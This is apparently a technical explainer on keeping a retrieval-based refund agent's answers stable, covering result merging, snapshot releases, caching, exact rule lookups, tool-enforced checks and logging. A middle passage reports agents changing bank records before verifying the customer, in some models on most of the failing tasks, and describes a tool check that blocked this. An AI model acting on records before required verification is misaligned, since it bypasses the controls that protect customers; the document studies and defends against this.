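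The article on canceling an order ranks first in one list but falls to fifth after merging. When each list has at most 61 items, a document in both lists always scores higher than a document in only one, because the lowest score for two appearances is 2/121 (0.0165) and the highest for one is 1/61 (0.0164). If a search with the second wording doesn't return the 14-day rule, merging can push the rule out of the top four even if it ranked first with the first wording.

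Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested this method at Dell on 115 synthetic support questions. Their baseline already combined BM25, dense retrieval and a reranker. They then had a model write a second version of each question, using three different prompts, and merged the two result lists:

| Prompt for the second wording | Right article in top 3, original only | Top 3, merged | Top 10, original only | Top 10, merged |
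|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37.4% | 38.3% | 51.3% | 47.8% |
| Second | 36.5% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Third | 36.5% | 40.9% | 50.4% | 44.4% |

None of the top-three gains was statistically significant, and the top-ten losses amount to only four to seven questions. The top ten may have gotten worse because of how the formula merges the two lists. With the second and third prompts, the lists shared only about one result, so the merged top ten holds that result and roughly the top half of each list. An article ranked eighth for the original question therefore usually drops out.

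Search time rose by about a fifth. Reranking the merged list against the new wording instead of the original cut the share of questions with the right article in first place from about 30% to between 8% and 16%. A system that merges searches should rerank against the customer's own question.

An agent could also keep every result from both searches, though this makes the input longer. If each wording independently finds a rule 70% of the time, together they find it 91% of the time, and the chance that one run finds it and another misses it falls from 42% to 16%. But extra searches can also make an agent more accurate and less consistent at once. If each wording finds the rule only 30% of the time, together they find it 51% of the time, and the chance of disagreement rises from 42% to 50%.

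### Combined search, rerankers and longer lists

Combining lexical and dense retrieval makes up for the weaknesses of each. However, the combination was not always the most stable option in the tests on COVID-19 papers.

Shi and colleagues ran the closest test on agents, giving their banking agents a keyword-search tool alongside the usual retriever. Task success changed by −2.1 to +5.4 percentage points, depending on the setup. Adding a reranker changed it by −1.6 to +1.6 points, and returning 20 documents instead of 10 changed it by −3.0 to +4.1 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the benchmark has only 97 tasks, so the tests could have missed a gain of several points.

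They also measured the share of required actions that the agents completed. Two of the 12 comparisons for rerankers and keyword tools showed a significant gain on this measure, both with the same retriever.

Agents may benefit little from better ranking because they can search again. The banking agents averaged 11.4 searches per task with BM25 and about 10 with dense retrieval, and had similar success with both. Shi and colleagues expect the search method to matter more for systems that allow only one or a few searches.

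A longer list can still protect a document near the cutoff. In the earlier example, the 14-day rule ranked fourth and the shop enlarged its collection from 1,000 articles to 1,250. The rule stays in the results if at least four of the top k places still hold old articles, each with a probability of 80%:

| Articles shown | Chance that the rule stays in the results |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 74% |
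| 6 | 90% |
| 8 | 99% |

This is a calculation for dense retrieval with ordinary new articles, not a test result. A longer list also uses more input and can bring in the outdated rule, which ranked just below the current one. The shop would then face conflicting evidence instead of missing evidence.

### Releasing a new snapshot

The shop can control changes to the collection by building each new index alongside the old one and switching only after comparing them. One version number should cover the documents, the passage splits, the embedding model and the search settings. Otherwise the software might compare query vectors from a new model with document vectors from an old one, which would make the rankings meaningless.

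Ning and Li recommend a four-stage comparison before release:

1. Choose the questions and fix all other settings.
2. Ask every question at least twice on each snapshot.
3. Compare the answers without telling the judge which snapshot they came from.
4. Review the important changes by hand, then decide whether to release.

They used this kind of comparison to measure changed answers but did not test it as a release policy. They checked their judge against a model from another company on 50 questions, and the two agreed on 95.7% of the answer pairs. The procedure requires at least four answers per question, plus the judging. A changed answer may be an improvement, so they leave the threshold for blocking a release to each application.

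The shop can start with a cheaper check that runs only the searches. If 300 representative refund queries all still retrieve the 14-day rule, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such queries fail to retrieve it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If any query fails, someone should look at it, even if the average is good.

A staged release then sends a small share of requests to the new snapshot. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 requests a day and the new snapshot causes a wrong payment in 0.5% of them. With 5% of requests on the new snapshot, the shop has a 39% chance of at least one wrong payment on the first day and a 95% chance within six days. It would make about three wrong payments in those six days, compared with about 60 after a full release. A staged release helps only if someone checks the payments. Each customer should also stay on one snapshot, or the release will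 create inconsistent answers.

Keeping the old snapshot lets the shop roll back quickly, but if the shop deleted the 30-day rule from the new snapshot, rolling back restores it. The shop therefore needs a separate list of withdrawn documents that applies to every snapshot. Rolling back also cannot recover payments the agent has already made.

Less frequent releases mean fewer changes but older information. If a rule can change on any day, the change reaches the agent an average of 3.5 days later with weekly releases and 15 days later with monthly ones. With 20 affected refund requests a day, the agent would decide about 70 requests under the old rule with weekly releases and about 300 with monthly ones. The shop could release ordinary articles on a schedule but publish changes to critical rules immediately.

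### How a cache can preserve a wrong answer

A cache stores a query's result and returns it when the same query is repeated. This saves time and keeps the results identical, but it does not make the first result more likely to be right.

Suppose the refund agent gives the right answer 70% of the time. Without a cache, there is a 42% chance that one of two customers gets a right answer and the other gets a wrong one. If the shop stores the first answer and gives it to everyone, customers all get the same answer, but there is a 30% chance that it is wrong for all of them until the cache expires. Average accuracy is still 70%, and the error is harder to spot because asking again returns the same answer.

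The agent may also keep giving customers a cached answer of "30 days" after the shop has deleted the old article. To prevent this, the software can store the snapshot version and document versions with each cache entry and discard the entry when any of them changes. Caching search results is safer than caching payment decisions, which also depend on the purchase date and the customer's history.

Some caches reuse an answer when a new query's embedding is close enough to an old query's. That brings back the problem of near-duplicates, since "cancel an order" and "return an order" might share an answer.

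### Taking critical rules out of the ranking

The refund period is too important to depend on whether an article ranks fourth or fifth. The shop could store it as a record that the agent looks up by an exact key, such as the type of refund, the country and the purchase date. The lookup returns either that record or an error, whereas a ranked search nearly always returns something, even if the right document is missing.

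Someone has to maintain these records, and the agent can still choose the wrong key. An error in a record would also affect every customer that record applies to. But the shop can test a small set of keys thoroughly, and adding help articles cannot push a record out of the results.

Alternatively, the shop can include its most important rules and the refund tool in the model's input for every conversation, without relying on retrieval to select them. This works only for a limited amount of text, since agents did poorly when Shi and colleagues loaded the bank's whole document collection into the input.

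### Procedures written as skills or code

In a June 2026 test that they later revised, Lim and colleagues compared two ways to give an agent fixed procedures on the τ-Knowledge banking tasks. One agent always had three skill files in its input, which described banking procedures, how to talk to customers and how to search. Together they took up about 4,600 tokens, or 2.4% of the length of the full document collection. The other agent followed a state machine, a program that moved it through phases such as verification, planning and execution and limited its tools in each phase. The table shows the change in task success, in percentage points, compared with the same model without either aid:

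| Model | Skills, documents supplied | Skills, search | Code, documents supplied | Code, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | +2.2 | −1.1 | −27.3 | −14.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | −3.3 | +4.2 | −18.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | +5.2 | −13.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | −3.1 | +7.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.4 | 0.0 | −20.2 | −2.1 |

Skill files did not raise success overall, but they did better when the agent had to search. Among tasks that only one of the two agents solved, the agent with skill files solved 36 and the agent without them solved 49 when they had the right documents. When they had to search, the counts were 37 with skill files and 22 without. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files supply information that search has missed, which supports keeping important procedures loaded.

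The evidence is only suggestive. The difference between the two settings was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the gain with search alone was not (p = 0.067). The pooled tests also count each of the 97 tasks once per model. Results on the same task are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study cannot show whether skill files make repeated runs more consistent.

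The files made individual changes to the bank's records 1 to 11 points more accurate in all ten combinations of model and search setting. They also raised the cost per task by 5% to 30% where costs were available.

The state machine did worse, partly because it could lose track of the current phase. It was supposed to stop the agent from changing records before verifying the customer, but with DeepSeek-v4-Pro the agent still made such changes in 4.4% of tasks, about the same as without the state machine (4.3%).

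Lim and colleagues then put the same check into the tools. Any attempt to change a record before verification returned a request to verify the customer first. Because the software blocked early changes, none of the 467 changes went through before verification. Blocking them did not reduce success, as the agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the check and 46.2% without it. The cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents.

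This test used one model that rarely made the mistake and already had the right documents. Blocking might do more harm with a model such as Haiku, which made the mistake far more often. With the documents supplied, skill files cut Haiku's mistake rate from 41.7% to 15.6% of tasks but also lowered its task success.

### Checks before an irreversible step

The same kind of check could cover the evidence for a payment as well as the customer's identity. The refund tool could refuse to pay unless:

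- the agent supplies the ID and version of the governing rule,
- that rule applied on the relevant date,
- the purchase falls within the refund period, as calculated by the software,
- and a second search, in different words, finds no conflicting rule.

If any check fails, the tool can send the case to a person. Lim and colleagues suggest extending their check to evidence but have not tested this.

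The second search is the weakest of these checks because searches often fail for the same reason. Judging by the hit rates in the Adobe study by Gupta and colleagues, when one run missed the correct page, a second run found it only about 5% to 13% of the time. Deliberately rewording the query or using another search method might do better. But two searches that both return the 30-day rule are weak evidence that the rule is current, so the version and date checks are more useful here.

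Whether to involve a person depends on the stakes. If a wrong payment costs L, its probability is p and a review costs c, a review that would catch the error pays for itself when

$$p\,L>c$$

If a review costs $3, reviewing a refund for a $40 kettle is worthwhile when the risk of a wrong refund is above 7.5%. For a $400 oven, the threshold is 0.75%. Reviewers also make mistakes and cause delays, so the real thresholds are higher. The shop can hold refunds for a few hours before paying them, which leaves time to correct errors. It should also check refusals, since a customer who is wrongly turned down may not complain.

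### Logging the evidence

Developers can use logs to see which measure is needed, though logging doesn't make search more stable. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes tests that record the question, settings, tool calls, query text, results, errors, retries and final answer for every run. From this record, a developer can tell whether a wrong result came from the choice of source, a failed tool or the model's reading of the output.

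A search agent's log needs to include the version of each document and some results below the cutoff, as well as the snapshot and the ranked lists. Without those lower results, a developer would see that the 14-day rule was missing but not that it had ranked fifth. The shop must also keep old document versions, or the log will point to text that no longer exists.

The results of individual searches are hard to recreate later. Lim and colleagues did not save them, so they could not calculate how many of the needed documents their retriever had found. Saving search records takes up storage and raises privacy concerns, since queries may contain customers' personal details. Storing document IDs instead of full text takes much less space, and the shop can delete or mask personal details after a set period.

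### Applying the measures to the refund agent

The shop should first delete the outdated article, which takes almost no effort and removes the source of the conflict. It should then move the refund period into a dated record, keep the refund tool loaded, and have that tool check the record before paying.

When the customer asks to return a kettle bought 20 days ago, the agent can still search the help articles to explain how returns work, but the refund decision no longer depends on that search. The tool looks up the rule for the purchase date, finds a 14-day limit and blocks the refund, even if an old note or cached answer gives 30 days. If the customer bought the kettle before the rule changed, the same lookup may return 30 days, and the refund should go through.

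The shop can use a simpler setup of tested snapshots and logged searches for its ordinary help articles. It has little reason to start with merged queries or a reranker, given the weak results so far, but it could try them if the logs show that useful articles often rank just below the cutoff.

The refund record now needs the most care. If someone enters 41 days instead of 14, the agent will overpay customers until somebody corrects the number, even if every search works. A second employee should therefore approve each change to the record.
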